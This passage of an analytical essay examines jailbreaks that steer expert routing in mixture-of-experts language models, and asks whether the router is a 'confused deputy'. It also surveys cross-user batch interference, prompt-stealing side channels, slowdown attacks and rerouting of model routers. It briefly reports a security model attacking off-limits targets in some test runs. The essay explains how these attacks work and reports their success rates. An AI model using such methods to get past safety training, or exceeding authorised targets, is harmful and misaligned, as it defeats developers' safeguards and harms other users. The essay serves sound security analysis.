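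| Mistral-Large | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 20.0% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| Average | 35.0% | 42.0% | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Adding Misrouter to FFA raised the success rate by 7.0 points on AdvBench and 2.5 on StrongREJECT, rather than the 18.9 points in the headline comparison. If the test sets contained 50 and 60 requests, as the percentages suggest, Misrouter added 21 successes in 300 attempts and 9 in 360. Without FFA, it succeeded only 4.3% of the time on AdvBench and 3.3% on StrongREJECT.

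Those low figures slightly support the argument that a prompt aimed at the router transfers better than one aimed at the answer. GCG worked 0.0% and 0.6% of the time, less often than sending the harmful request alone, which worked 1.7% and 1.4% of the time. But the researchers didn't test GCG combined with FFA, so it isn't clear whether the combined attack did better because the added text targeted routing or because adding any optimised text to FFA helps.

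Phi-4, one of the six services, provides an accidental test because it has no expert router. Fei and colleagues list this Microsoft model among their MoE targets, and they prepared its prompts on Phi-3.5-MoE. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with 14 billion parameters that closely follows the earlier phi-3-medium, and its account of the architecture includes no experts. Microsoft's catalogue page, *Phi-4*, and its *Phi-4 Model Card* both call the model dense.

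The combined attack nevertheless raised the success rate on Phi-4 from zero to 10.0% on AdvBench and 3.3% on StrongREJECT. Expert routing can't explain either increase. Both were larger than the average increase on the other five services, which was 6.4 points on AdvBench and 2.3 on StrongREJECT. By the estimate above, Phi-4 accounts for 7 of the 30 extra successes.

Seven successes are too few to show that Misrouter works equally well on dense models, but they do show that a prompt optimised with routing in mind can succeed for some other reason, perhaps because models from one developer refuse in similar ways. The same could be true of the other services, including GPT-4o mini, which had the largest gain on AdvBench and whose architecture OpenAI didn't publish at release.

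This matters for the criterion that a separate attack class needs a component dense models lack. An obvious test would be to prepare prompts on an MoE model and send them to several matched pairs of dense and MoE models. Neither study was designed to do that, and Phi-4 is the only known dense model in either set of text results.

Transfer worked better when the target was a fine-tuned copy of the model used to prepare the prompts. On six such copies, Fei and colleagues found that Misrouter raised FFA's average success on AdvBench from 47.0% to 68.7%. On five related models, Xu and colleagues found that success rose from 27.7% with unaltered requests to 61.2% with altered ones. Fine-tuned copies probably route inputs much as the originals do, so we would expect these gains if routing mattered. But the copies also inherit the rest of the original model, and even GCG, which ignores routing,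 averaged 29.0% on the copies in Fei's study, compared with 8.0% for unaltered requests.

### How routing can follow topic and still affect refusal

RouteHijack and the RASET tests measured different things, so RouteHijack's large shifts need not conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that routing changes far more with topic than with refusal. The RASET tests compared the main experts across every layer. In RouteHijack, Xu and colleagues looked only at experts they had picked out in advance, using prompts optimised to change those experts' scores. The large shifts show that the optimisation worked, but ordinary harmful requests may not move the routes as much.

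A large change in a few experts can also disappear in an average over all of them. If $m$ of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 384 selections differ between two texts, the average overlap across its 48 layers is

$$8 - \frac{m}{48}$$

*SAFEX* made the same model refuse 22 points less often by masking 12 experts. A difference of 12 experts would lower the overlap only slightly, to 7.75 out of 8. The RASET overlap between refusals and compliant answers in this model was 7.18, which corresponds to about 39 different experts.

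Evidence from outside safety research supports the idea that one expert can matter this much. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studied a router that selects experts by their similarity to the token. Blocking a single well-matched expert lowered the probability of the relevant output by 33.7% on prompts about time and by 23.2% on prompts about geography. Blocking a random expert had no effect, and blocking up to 99 neighbours of the time expert as well made almost no further difference. For two other categories, blocking the matching expert had no effect either, because the router rarely selected it.

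Refusal may not be concentrated in so few experts. In GPT-OSS-20B, Marbut and colleagues found what looked like a handful of safety experts when they counted only the top expert for each token. When they counted all four selected experts, most of that pattern vanished, and the entropy of the counts, which measures how evenly selections are spread, rose by 38%. If refusal in this model doesn't depend on a few experts, there is no small group that a prompt could steer tokens away from to prevent it.

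Misrouter's results on GPT-OSS are consistent with that. Its prompts barely changed the routing score, from 18.46 to 18.34 on AdvBench, yet they succeeded 24.0% of the time. Combining Misrouter with FFA succeeded 10.0% of the time, and every other attack succeeded 2.0% of the time or less. The small shift could have been enough to help, or the prompts could have worked through something the routing score doesn't measure.

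So the RASET results neither rule out a routing attack nor support one. A small average shift could include a decisive change in a few experts, but showing that the change is decisive requires intervening on the routes while the attack is running.

### Regenerating the answer with the routes held

The most direct test of cause is the one proposed earlier, restoring the original routes while keeping the attack prompt. On an open model, it would work like this:

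1. Give the model the plain harmful request, which it refuses, and record the experts it selects.
2. Give it the attack prompt and confirm that it now complies.
3. Give it the attack prompt again, but force it to use the experts recorded for the refused request.
4. Compare the new answer with the other two.

One test would run the attack prompt through the plain request's experts. If the model still complies, the change in routing was a by-product. The reverse test would run the plain request through the attack prompt's experts.

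Step 3 is harder than it sounds because the attack prompt contains extra tokens with no recorded experts. Adding a phrase at the end of the request leaves the earlier routes unchanged. The useful tokens to compare are therefore the fixed ones that close the user's message, since they occur in both prompts and the model produces the first word of its answer from them. Researchers could keep those tokens on their recorded experts and see whether the answer still begins by complying.

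A refusal and a compliant answer contain different words, so researchers need a different reference for the rest of the answer. They could run the model on the plain request followed by the compliant answer and record which experts it selects. They would also need to hold the routes fixed in the same way on harmless requests, to check that the intervention doesn't simply damage the model.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Fei and colleagues report such a test, and no published study appears to have run one on a prompt-based attack. The closest experiment is in *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind RASET. It pushed the hidden states of MoE models towards compliance instead of altering prompts, both with and without letting the routes change.

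On Mixtral, four existing methods of altering hidden states had an average attack success rate of 9.5% when the router was free to change its expert selections, no better than the 12.0% reported for the unaltered model. With the selections fixed to those from the unaltered run, the average rose to 51.8%. The same experts that normally took part in refusals could therefore produce harmful answers, and letting the routes change made the attack less successful.

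Their own method relies on the fact that a router sees only part of the hidden state. If the router's learned matrix is $R$ and the hidden state is $h$, the scores are $Rh$. Adding a change $\delta$ leaves every score in that layer the same whenever

$$R\,\delta = 0$$

In Kimi K3, for example, the router turns 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, so its input can change in at least 6,272 independent directions without affecting the scores. Such a change can still alter what the selected experts compute. It can also affect routers in later layers, so the researchers corrected the hidden state there as well.

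Across six models, altering the hidden state without protecting the routes had an average success rate of 14.6%. Protecting the routes raised it to 53.3%, with a gain of at least 20 points in every model. A check of the protection on Mixtral found that it reduced the difference in router scores between altered and unaltered runs. In the later layers reported, the difference fell from as much as 0.119 to no more than 0.004, on a scale where zero means that the two sets of scores point in the same direction.

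Other evidence casts doubt on the claim that changes in routing weaken attacks that alter hidden states. Marbut and colleagues also altered Mixtral's hidden states, left the router free to respond, and reached success rates of 77% to 92%. The free-routing methods in *RARE* may therefore have been weak for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues used the same strength of change with and without protection, but the best strength may differ between the two conditions. They also counted any answer that a classifier labelled harmful as a success, though their RASET study had shown that this standard includes many useless answers.

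Even allowing for these doubts, a model can stop refusing while its routes stay almost the same. This counts against the idea that harmful answers require a change of experts, but it doesn't show how RouteHijack or Misrouter works. Those attacks were designed to change the routing, which the experiment in *RARE* was designed to avoid. An attacker also can't use a prompt to change only the directions that have no effect on the router.

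Qwen1.5-MoE would be a good model for the missing test. RouteHijack and Misrouter both succeed on it at least 80% of the time, and masking has already shown that its refusals depend on which experts are available. If the attack prompts still worked there with the original routes in place, it would be hard to argue that they work because they change the routing.

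## Testing the router against the definition of a confused deputy

Even if the missing test showed that routing changes cause the harmful answers, the router would be a confused deputy only if the attack also misused a permission that the attacker lacked.

### Two influences in one hidden state

The comparison is most convincing where the router computes its scores. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not keep their authority apart. Two parties also shape a language model's behaviour, the developer through training and often a system prompt, and the user through the text of the request. By the time a token reaches a router, both influences are in the same hidden state, a list of numbers with no record of which part came from whom.

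A simplified calculation shows how this affects the selection. Attention builds a hidden state partly by adding up contributions from earlier tokens. Let $a$ be the part that comes from the developer's system prompt and $b$ the part that comes from the user's request. The router multiplies the total by its matrix $R$, so

$$R(a+b) = Ra + Rb$$

An expert might get 1.2 points from the system prompt and 0.3 from the request, or the reverse. Its score is 1.5 either way, and top-$k$ selection uses only the total. In a real model, this split is artificial, because the user's words partly determine how much information attention draws from the system prompt, and training shaped every number in the calculation.

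The same difficulty affects whole agents. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, checking whether an agent's action was authorised requires knowing which inputs acted as instructions for that action. Nothing records this explicitly, so a defence has to infer it from what happens inside the network.

Gallo's account of how deputies go wrong also seems to fit the router. In that account, a deputy holds several sources of authority, and a selection function picks one that permits the requested action, regardless of whose request led to it. A router likewise selects from a set of experts, regardless of whose words produced the hidden state.

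But experts aren't sources of authority. Tymshare's "switch hats" call worked because the compiler had two sets of permissions to choose from. A similar call would do nothing for a router, because selecting expert 17 "on the user's authority" would have the same result as selecting it "on the developer's authority". The user and the developer both influence the selection, but that doesn't give the router any permissions. The user's words are also supposed to affect which experts process them.

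### Three things the user might not be allowed to have

Gallo's four conditions all concern a privilege, meaning an operation on some resource. Whether a routing attack meets them depends on which privilege it is supposed to misuse. The table shows the results for three candidate privileges.

| Condition | Running a particular expert | Giving an answer forbidden to everyone | Giving an answer reserved for vetted users |
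|---|---|---|---|
| The user lacks the privilege | No | Yes | Yes |
| The deputy has the privilege | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user sends a request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The request leads the deputy to exercise the privilege | Yes | No, since it has none | Yes, if the attack works |
| Candidate for the deputy | The router | The router or the model | The whole service |

Any user's text is allowed to activate any expert, and load balancing during training encourages the router to use them all. Researchers label some experts "under-aligned", but only afterwards, from statistics. A user whose prompt activates one of these experts has done nothing that the developer forbids. On a shared server, the boundaries that matter are between users. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes an attack across such a boundary, in which one user's queries change a toy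 model's output for another user.

RouteHijack and Misrouter mostly try to elicit answers that a developer doesn't want the model to give anyone, so the model has no more permission to give them than the user has to get them. The model can give them because it learned the information in training and safety training didn't remove it. Tymshare's compiler had a license that let it write to BILL, but a model that explains how to build a weapon isn't using any license, so the attacker has no authority to borrow.

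The user is entitled to make the program running the model send text, since that is what the service is for. The program's permission to send text is therefore not a privilege the user lacks, even if one counts a harmful answer as only text. Defining the privilege narrowly enough to exclude the user would also exclude the model.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* separates jailbreaks from confused deputies in much the same way. It defines a jailbreak as a request for an objective that the agent should refuse in every context, such as help with a biological weapon, even if the user is an authenticated researcher. In its example of a confused deputy, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the personnel database for administrative work, and it wrongly uses that access to answer instead of using the employee's permissions. Switching to the user's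 permissions wouldn't help with the weapon request, because nobody has permission for that. By these definitions, a prompt that steers a router to get a universally forbidden answer is a jailbreak.

**Giving a restricted answer.** Some AI companies now give vetted security professionals answers that they withhold from other users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how GPT-5.5 handles a request for a working demonstration of a published security flaw. The model writes the demonstration for users with vetted access. For users with ordinary access, either the system flags the chat or the model declines and offers defensive help instead.

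OpenAI has since expanded the programme under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a tier called Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity screening applied to ordinary users. Anthropic has a similar programme, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Qualifying professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer blocks from the classifiers that screen requests.

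Suppose an ordinary user finds a prompt that gets GPT-5.5 to write the demonstration. The user isn't allowed to have it, the service is allowed to produce it for other people, and the user's request leads the service to produce it. All four conditions hold. The user also named the flaw, so this could be a confused deputy even in the narrow sense, which requires the attacker to designate the object.

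This conclusion depends on how we describe the privilege. The service has it if we describe it as "write the demonstration", but not if we describe it as "write the demonstration for an unvetted user", in which case the answer is merely forbidden. The first description seems more natural and matches the salary example, in which the agent may read the database but should consider who is asking. However, the definition doesn't settle which description to use.

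Even on the favourable description, the deputy is the whole service, including the account records, the screening and the model. The router has no permission to release answers. If Hardy's compiler had contained a subroutine for reading file names, the deputy would still have been the compiler, because Tymshare gave the license to the compiler as a whole. A service with the same vetting process and a dense model, which has no router, would meet the definition just as well.

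A routing attack might not be enough to get the restricted answer. The screening around the model is part of what separates ordinary users from vetted ones. A prompt that changes the model's routes doesn't change the user's account or switch off the screening, so the attack would also have to get past the screening.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that this kind of case is narrower than it looks. On an internal test of requests about advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. It refuses nearly all of these requests even from approved defenders, so the answers are much closer to forbidden than to restricted for this model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95.0%, but OpenAI offers it only through a separate tier, Daybreak Red. Ordinary users can't send it requests, so the third condition fails.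 A confused deputy is possible only where the same service takes requests from both groups and is allowed to give one group an answer that it should withhold from the other.

OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model in the programme. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company released it on November 5 to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, whose API requests must by default come from approved networks. OpenAI also trained the model to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test that surrounded a difficult task with vulnerable but off-limits services, it broke this rule in 0.07% of runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. A confused deputy could break rules of these kinds, but they apply to customers, networks and targets, and none of them restricts whose text an expert may process.

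### The router as a branching program

The outcome-based definition from Rajani and colleagues doesn't require anyone to identify a request or a privilege, so it could give a different result. Consider a router that selects one of two experts, with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$. If $x$ is the hidden state and $y$ is the layer's output, the layer does this:

$$\text{if } z_1 \ge z_2 \text{ then } y := w_1 f_1(x) \text{ else } y := w_2 f_2(x)$$

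The layer closely resembles the paper's program that writes 41 or 42 depending on the adversary's truth value, because the user's text affects which branch the layer takes. The text also affects $x$, and therefore the value each branch produces, so the layer also has something in common with the paper's program that copies the adversary's value.

Capabilities don't stop either of those attacks. They also wouldn't help with a router, because a prompt doesn't contain a reference to an expert, and the layer's code already has references to all of them. If a developer replaced the expert numbers with unforgeable keys, the router would still select the same experts.

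To apply the definition, we choose a protected location and ask whether the user can influence its final value without being able to write that value there directly. A model's output is often partly random, so we assume that the random choices are fixed and the same prompt always gives the same answer.

One possible location is a file on the user's own computer where the answer is saved. The user influences what the file contains, but could also have typed the same text into it. The definition's only test is whether some code exists that would write the same value, so it doesn't matter whether the adversary knows what to write. Even a full set of instructions for a weapon therefore doesn't count as an attack.

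The definition gives this seemingly absurd result because Rajani and colleagues designed it for a different problem, protecting data from unauthorised changes. They left restrictions on reading aside and let code read any location it has a reference to. A harmful answer is dangerous because of what the user learns from it, which their definition doesn't cover.

The official record of the model's reply might be a better choice of protected location. Only the developer's system may write to it, but the user can influence its contents because different questions normally produce different replies. The model therefore fails the test even when a user asks for the capital of France. Treating the layer's output $y$ as the protected location gives the same result.

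Only a model that ignored its prompts would pass this test. Rajani and colleagues give the example of a program that always writes 1 to a protected location, whatever the adversary does. Every useful language model fails, with or without a router, so we can't learn anything about routing attacks from a failure.

### Deciding which influence was intended

Endorsement was meant to exempt influence that the owner wants. A developer wants users to influence the model's answers, so it could endorse the code that produces them. But endorsement exempts a whole block of code. That works for the compiler, where billing and output are in separate blocks, but in a router the same multiplication by $R$ helps to select experts for a cooking question and for a harmful request disguised as one. If the developer endorses that step, no routing attack counts as a confused deputy, but without the endorsement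 every ordinary question does.

Someone would therefore have to say which influence on the router was unintended. Intent to deceive isn't a good criterion, because an innocent user could write the same words and get the same routes. The size of the routing shift isn't a good one either, because an ordinary change of subject can also change the routes a lot. The use of a particular expert is also a poor criterion, unless the developer has a rule about who may use it.

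The billing example suggests another approach. The compiler's owner wants customers to affect their bills, but only in ways that produce legitimate charges. A developer could likewise let users influence answers in any way that keeps them within a permitted set. This is a sensible rule and roughly the aim of existing safety training. But compliance depends only on the answer, so a jailbreak would break the rule even if every route stayed the same, and a refusal would satisfy it even after a large routing shift.

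Provenance tracking, which labels values by their least trusted source, doesn't separate the two kinds of influence either. Attention mixes information from the user's message into every later hidden state, which is why the router resembles Hardy's compiler. Those hidden states all get the user's label, and so does everything the model computes from them. Even the simpler version of the method, which tracks only values, would therefore block every reply that took account of the user's question.

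### What an expert would need

Rajani and colleagues use "principal" broadly enough to include a function or a section of code, and an expert is a function. But experts lack the other properties of a principal. In Rajani and colleagues' language, a principal also has a place in an order of trust and can own memory locations. Gallo requires a principal to have a set of privileges and to be able to express an intent within them.

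An expert fits better into Gallo's category of executor, which is anything that carries out a step, including a simple function. Executors can take part in a confused-deputy attack, as the compiler's subroutines did. But Gallo's definition requires the deputy to be a principal with privileges, so an executor with no privileges can't be the deputy.

Experts lack four things that usually matter in access control:

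- **An identity.** An expert's number is only its position in a list. A developer could swap experts 17 and 40 in one layer, along with the router settings that belong to them, and the model would give the same answers.
- **Credentials.** Each selected expert receives the hidden state and nothing else. It has no information about whose request it is processing, apart from whatever traces the text has left in those numbers.
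- **A separate owner.** In the models discussed so far, one developer controls all the experts and distributes them as parts of a single model. When the router switches from one expert to another, the work doesn't pass from one party to another.
- **The power to refuse.** An expert returns an output for any hidden state it receives. The router can't turn a request away either, because top-$k$ selection always picks $k$ experts, even if every score is low. The operating system at Tymshare could have refused to open BILL, but a router has no equivalent of an error message. The model refuses only by writing a refusal, which takes hundreds of expert selections for every token.

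A developer could try to supply what is missing, for example by reserving certain experts for vetted users. Joint training makes this difficult because what an expert learns depends on which tokens it receives and which other experts process them, and nobody assigns dangerous knowledge to a particular expert. A reserved expert would probably do some work that ordinary requests need, while some of the knowledge the developer wanted to restrict would remain in other experts, shared experts or attention layers.

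The way a layer combines its experts causes a further problem. Suppose that two experts contribute to one number in the hidden state. If their outputs are 10 and 5, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the layer produces

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$$

Outputs of 12 and 4 with equal weights would also produce 8. Later layers receive only the total, so they can't determine which experts contributed to it or how much. Even if only one of the two experts had permission to contribute to a certain kind of answer, that distinction would disappear when the layer added their outputs.

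A permission check would therefore have to come either before the addition, when the router selects the experts and there isn't yet an answer to check, or after the model has produced some text, when the check would apply to the output of the whole model. Overwriting BILL, by contrast, began with a single request to open a file, which the operating system could have checked when it arrived. No single expert selection corresponds to giving a harmful answer in the way that request corresponded to overwriting the file. The masking experiments suggest that some experts may have a large effect on whether the model refuses, but that doesn't mean they hold a permission.

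### Calling the router confused anyway

No published paper appears to call an expert router a confused deputy. Jiang and colleagues write about "unsafe routes", and RouteHijack calls its method a jailbreak. But one could reasonably argue that security terms often spread beyond their original definitions, and that any component is a confused deputy if misleading input makes it do something useful for an attacker. A steered router would fit that broader definition.

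This looser use is partly right. Hardy's compiler ran as programmed, and so does a steered router, which still selects the experts with the highest scores, so looking for a programming error in the router would be a waste of time. The comparison also draws attention to how the developer's influence mixes with the user's, which makes language models harder to defend.

However, the looser use of the term leaves out the rule that makes something a deputy. Suppose a tenant who isn't allowed to change a building's heating holds an ice pack against the thermostat, and the boiler comes on. The thermostat is a confused deputy in the broad sense, because it controls something the tenant has no permission to control. If tenants were free to set the heating as they liked, the same trick would still work, but it would only be an odd way to turn on the boiler, because there would be no rule to get around.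 A router is like this second case, because it has no comparable rule about who may use its experts.

Without that requirement, the term would also apply to a spam filter that lets through a misspelled advertisement, an image classifier that mislabels an altered photograph, and any part of a dense model that responds to a jailbreak. Security researchers already have a better term for this wider problem: a lack of information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted data can't influence trusted data. Rajani and colleagues prove that this property is strictly stronger than freedom from confused-deputy attacks, so a program can lack it without being a confused deputy. Saying that a prompt has an unwanted influence on the router describes the problem without implying that anyone's permissions were misused.

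Saying that an attacker "confused the router" also suggests that the router's selections caused the harmful answer, which the experiments on RouteHijack and Misrouter haven't established. "Routing shift" describes the measurement without suggesting what caused the answer.

The main problem for defenders is that the term "confused deputy" leads them to the wrong remedies. The usual advice for a confused deputy is to keep the requester's identity attached to a request, or to make the deputy use the requester's permissions. This works for an agent with tools. In one of Gallo's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files. If the original request carried permission only to summarise, a check outside the model can block the deletion regardless of which experts processed the text. A company that saw the router as the confused deputy might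 focus on retraining the router and leave the agent with permission to delete the files.

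## Cases in which routing does cross a boundary between users, models or owners

Steering the router inside one model isn't a confused-deputy attack, because no rule restricts whose text an expert may process. Such rules can exist where several users share a server, where a router selects between whole models or tools, and where experts belong to different owners.

### One user's text in another user's batch

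A server usually groups requests from several users into a batch and runs them through the model together. With ordinary top-$k$ selection, each token still gets the experts with the highest scores, whatever else is in the batch. But some MoE designs also limit how many tokens each expert may process, to avoid wasting computation and memory. For a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ tokens each, $n$ experts per layer and $k$ selections per token, the limit (rounded to a whole number) is

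$$\text{capacity} = \frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}$$

where $C$ is a margin that the operator sets. At $C = 1$, the experts have exactly enough room if the tokens spread evenly. Once an expert is full, further tokens have to skip it or go elsewhere, so one user's tokens can take places that another user's tokens would have had.

Hayes and colleagues tested this on Mixtral after adding a limit on how many tokens each expert could take, since the standard version has none. The batch contained eight texts of 12 tokens each, and each expert could take 38 of the 96 tokens. Seven texts belonged to the attacker, and the victim's text came last and asked for 1 + 1. At first, the model's most likely answer was 2, with a probability of 25.9%, followed by 1 with about 20%. When the attacker's text filled an expert that the victim's text had been using, 1 became the most likely answer. The same attack texts also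 changed the model's answer for one of the two other sums tested. The attack failed when the victim's text came first or when each expert could take at least half of the batch.

The two users are separate principals, and the right at stake is control over the victim's reply. The serving system has permission to alter that reply and the attacker does not, yet the attacker's text changed it. The unintended influence is also easy to identify here, because nobody wants a stranger's text to change the answer to a sum. The serving system is therefore a confused deputy in the broad sense. It isn't one in the narrow sense, because the attacker never designates the victim's reply, and the researchers put both users' texts in the same batch themselves.

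### Which models are exposed

Most current models don't have this weakness by default. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all use the same basic design, in which the router selects experts for each token separately. Without a capacity limit, one user's tokens can't displace another user's tokens from their selected experts.

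However, some methods for running models faster make a token's routing depend on other tokens in the batch again. When a model writes answers for a small batch, it spends much of the time fetching experts from memory. If 16 tokens each select 8 of 128 experts and the choices spread evenly, a layer has to fetch about 82 experts. Oncescu and colleagues reduce this number by guaranteeing each token only its first few choices and filling its remaining places with experts that the server is fetching for other tokens anyway. On Qwen3-30B, this cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39% with no significant loss of accuracy.

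*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) goes further and sets a fixed number of experts for the whole batch. The server fetches the experts whose absence would change the layer's output most across all the tokens, so a token can lose even its top-ranked expert if that expert matters little to the other tokens. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) restores capacity limits to relieve overloaded experts. It notes that dropping tokens by position makes the result depend on the order of the batch. Dropping the lowest-scoring tokens removes that dependence, but one user's higher-scoring token can still displace another user's token.

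In all of these methods, other users' text helps determine which experts process a request. An operator must choose to install them, and no published attack appears to target them. The guarantee in *Opportunistic Expert Activation* should also limit the damage from an attack, because other users cannot remove a token's few highest-ranked experts.

A much smaller dependence exists even without them. According to *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), the default software for GPUs (the processors that run these models) computes slightly different numbers for a request depending on what else is in the batch. In an MoE model, such a difference could swap two experts whose scores are almost equal. An attacker would struggle to control such a small effect, and the serving program vLLM has a slower mode that removes it.

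Expert capacity is one of several shared resources through which one user can affect another, and the others also exist in systems without MoE models. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) describes applications that join several people's questions into one prompt, where one question can alter the answers to the others. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a search for valid requests that corrupt or delay other people's requests through a server's shared resources.

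### Reading another user's prompt

When users share experts, an attacker can also learn what someone else wrote. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects its highest-scoring tokens from the batch, instead of each token selecting its experts. If an attacker guesses the victim's next token correctly, the guess and the real token get the same score. If an expert has room for only one of them, their order in the batch determines which one it takes. The attacker can detect the result in the output for the guess.

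The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 messages under very favourable conditions. The model was the first two layers of Mixtral, converted to expert-choice routing. Each message was one common English word, which the researchers split into letters. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the batch order and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems at present. Researchers still use expert-choice routing, though. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to a type of model that refines many tokens at once. A service built on such a model would be exposed if its experts chose among several users' tokens together.

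*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that need no special routing. The attacker runs a program on the same machine as the model and watches for traces of expert activity, such as changes in memory use. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 353 of 1,664 experts had significantly different workloads for prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia. For liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more alike, the number was 85. The attacks inferred private details in healthcare prompts with 99.8% success and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses. They require access that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have, such as to the same processor core or the GPU's performance counters.

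Both attacks violate someone's privacy, but neither is clearly a confused deputy. The system reads the victim's message because the victim sent it. It has no permission to show the message to another user, so the attacker has no such permission to exploit. The attacker in *MoEcho* doesn't have to send the victim's system a request. Security engineers call this kind of leak a side channel. Leaks between users also occur without expert routing. *HijackKV* (2026) lists several studies in which caches that stored intermediate results for reuse across users revealed what people had typed.

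### Slowing down other users

Operators often spread a large model's experts over several GPUs. Every GPU has to finish its part of a layer before any of them can continue, so one overloaded GPU delays the rest. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that highly repetitive text can cause such an overload, because the router sends nearly all of the text's tokens to the same few experts. Load balancing during training is meant to prevent this, but the servers they studied had no equivalent limit when running the model.

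If $G$ GPUs each hold $m$ experts per layer, the busiest GPU can have at most

$$\frac{\min(k, m)}{k/G}$$

times its fair share of the work. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, where $k = 8$ and $m = 16$, the maximum is eight. For Mixtral, with one expert on each GPU and two selections per token, it is four. The real overload is usually smaller, because the attacker can't choose which experts receive the text, and those experts may be on different GPUs.

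Huang and colleagues report that the attack increased the wait for the first word of an answer by 20% to 148% across 13 models on eight GPUs. The batches in those tests contained only attack prompts, so the figures don't directly measure other users' waits, although later users would have to queue behind the slow batch. When attack prompts made up half of the batch, everyone in it waited 7% to 65% longer.

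The MoE design seems to make services easier to slow down. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) tested an older attack, which makes a model write very long answers, on a dense model. Even when half to three quarters of the requests were hostile, ordinary users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first word. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed, but the attack with repetitive text relies on a component that dense models lack. Relying on such a component was one of the criteria for a separate attack class, and this attack meets it more clearly than any jailbreak does.

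However, it is a weak example of a confused deputy. The right at stake is a fair share of the server, and on a shared server every request delays the others a little. Operators accept this, much as Tymshare accepted that customers' programs would change the statistics file. A customer who sends very repetitive text but stays within the permitted number of requests may not have broken any rule. The researchers' own term, "denial of service", describes the harm whether or not the customer broke a rule.

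### Routers that choose between whole models

Some services use a different kind of router, which reads a request and sends it to one of several complete models, often choosing between an expensive, capable model and a cheaper one. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found that adding certain text to any query could make such routers choose the expensive model. They call resistance to this manipulation "control plane integrity" and treat it as a separate problem in AI safety.

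Routing affects safety when the models refuse different things. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested four open routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral. They sent 50 harmful requests, each in plain form and in four kinds of jailbreak, for a total of 250 prompts. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76.0%. Without an attack on the router, each router sent about half of the prompts to each model.

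If an attack did nothing except change which model answered, and a share $s$ of the prompts went to Mixtral, the expected percentage of harmful answers would be

$$76.0\,s + 10.4\,(1 - s)$$

The table compares this estimate with the results of the most successful attack on each router.

| Router | Sent to Mixtral under attack | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers under attack | Estimate from the formula |
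|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 96.2% | 42.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Similarity ranking | 72.6% | 45.2% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| BERT classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% | 50.7% |
| Language-model classifier | 67.0% | 40.4% | 50.8% | 54.4% |

The formula comes within four points of every result, so the change of model explains most of the harm. This is much stronger evidence of cause than anyone has for prompts that steer experts, partly because whole models are easy to test separately. But the attacks were far from reliable. Against the language-model classifier, two of the three slightly reduced the share of prompts sent to Mixtral.

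An attacker may not need to manipulate the router. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes tests in which routers sent most harmful requests to the weaker of two models, which complied every time. The routers selected the model each request seemed to need, without accounting for which would handle it more safely.

The switch to a weaker model resembles a protocol downgrade, in which an attacker interferes while two computers are agreeing on how to encrypt their messages, so that they choose an old method the attacker can break. In both cases, the attacker's input makes the system use a less safe option than the best one it supports. However, a protocol downgrade harms both communicating parties, whereas a user who reroutes a harmful request is one of the parties.

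Whether the router is a confused deputy depends on who may use the weaker model. If users can pick that model from a menu, being routed to it gives them no new access, and the attack is an ordinary jailbreak. But if the company reserves the model for internal testing, or offers it with fewer safeguards only to approved customers, the router has access that the user lacks. An attacker who gets a prompt through to the model then misuses the router's access. If the prompt also names the model, the case meets the narrow definition.

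The right to spend money can create the same kind of boundary. In one attack in *RerouteGuard*, someone intercepts another person's queries and adds text that makes the router send them to the expensive model. On a set of maths questions, the attacks diverted between 41% and 99% of the queries that would have gone to the cheap model. The router has the right to spend the victim's money and the attacker does not, so the router is a confused deputy.

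Evidence about commercial services is weaker. Adversa AI, a security company, claims in *PROMISQROUTE* (2025) that adding a few words to harmful requests made ChatGPT's router send them to a weaker model than GPT-5's reasoning version. Its evidence is screenshots and reply speeds, and it admits that it could not guarantee which model had answered. The added words might instead have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, or made the same model spend less time reasoning. *RerouteGuard* repeats the claim as fact, but its tests covered only the four open routers.

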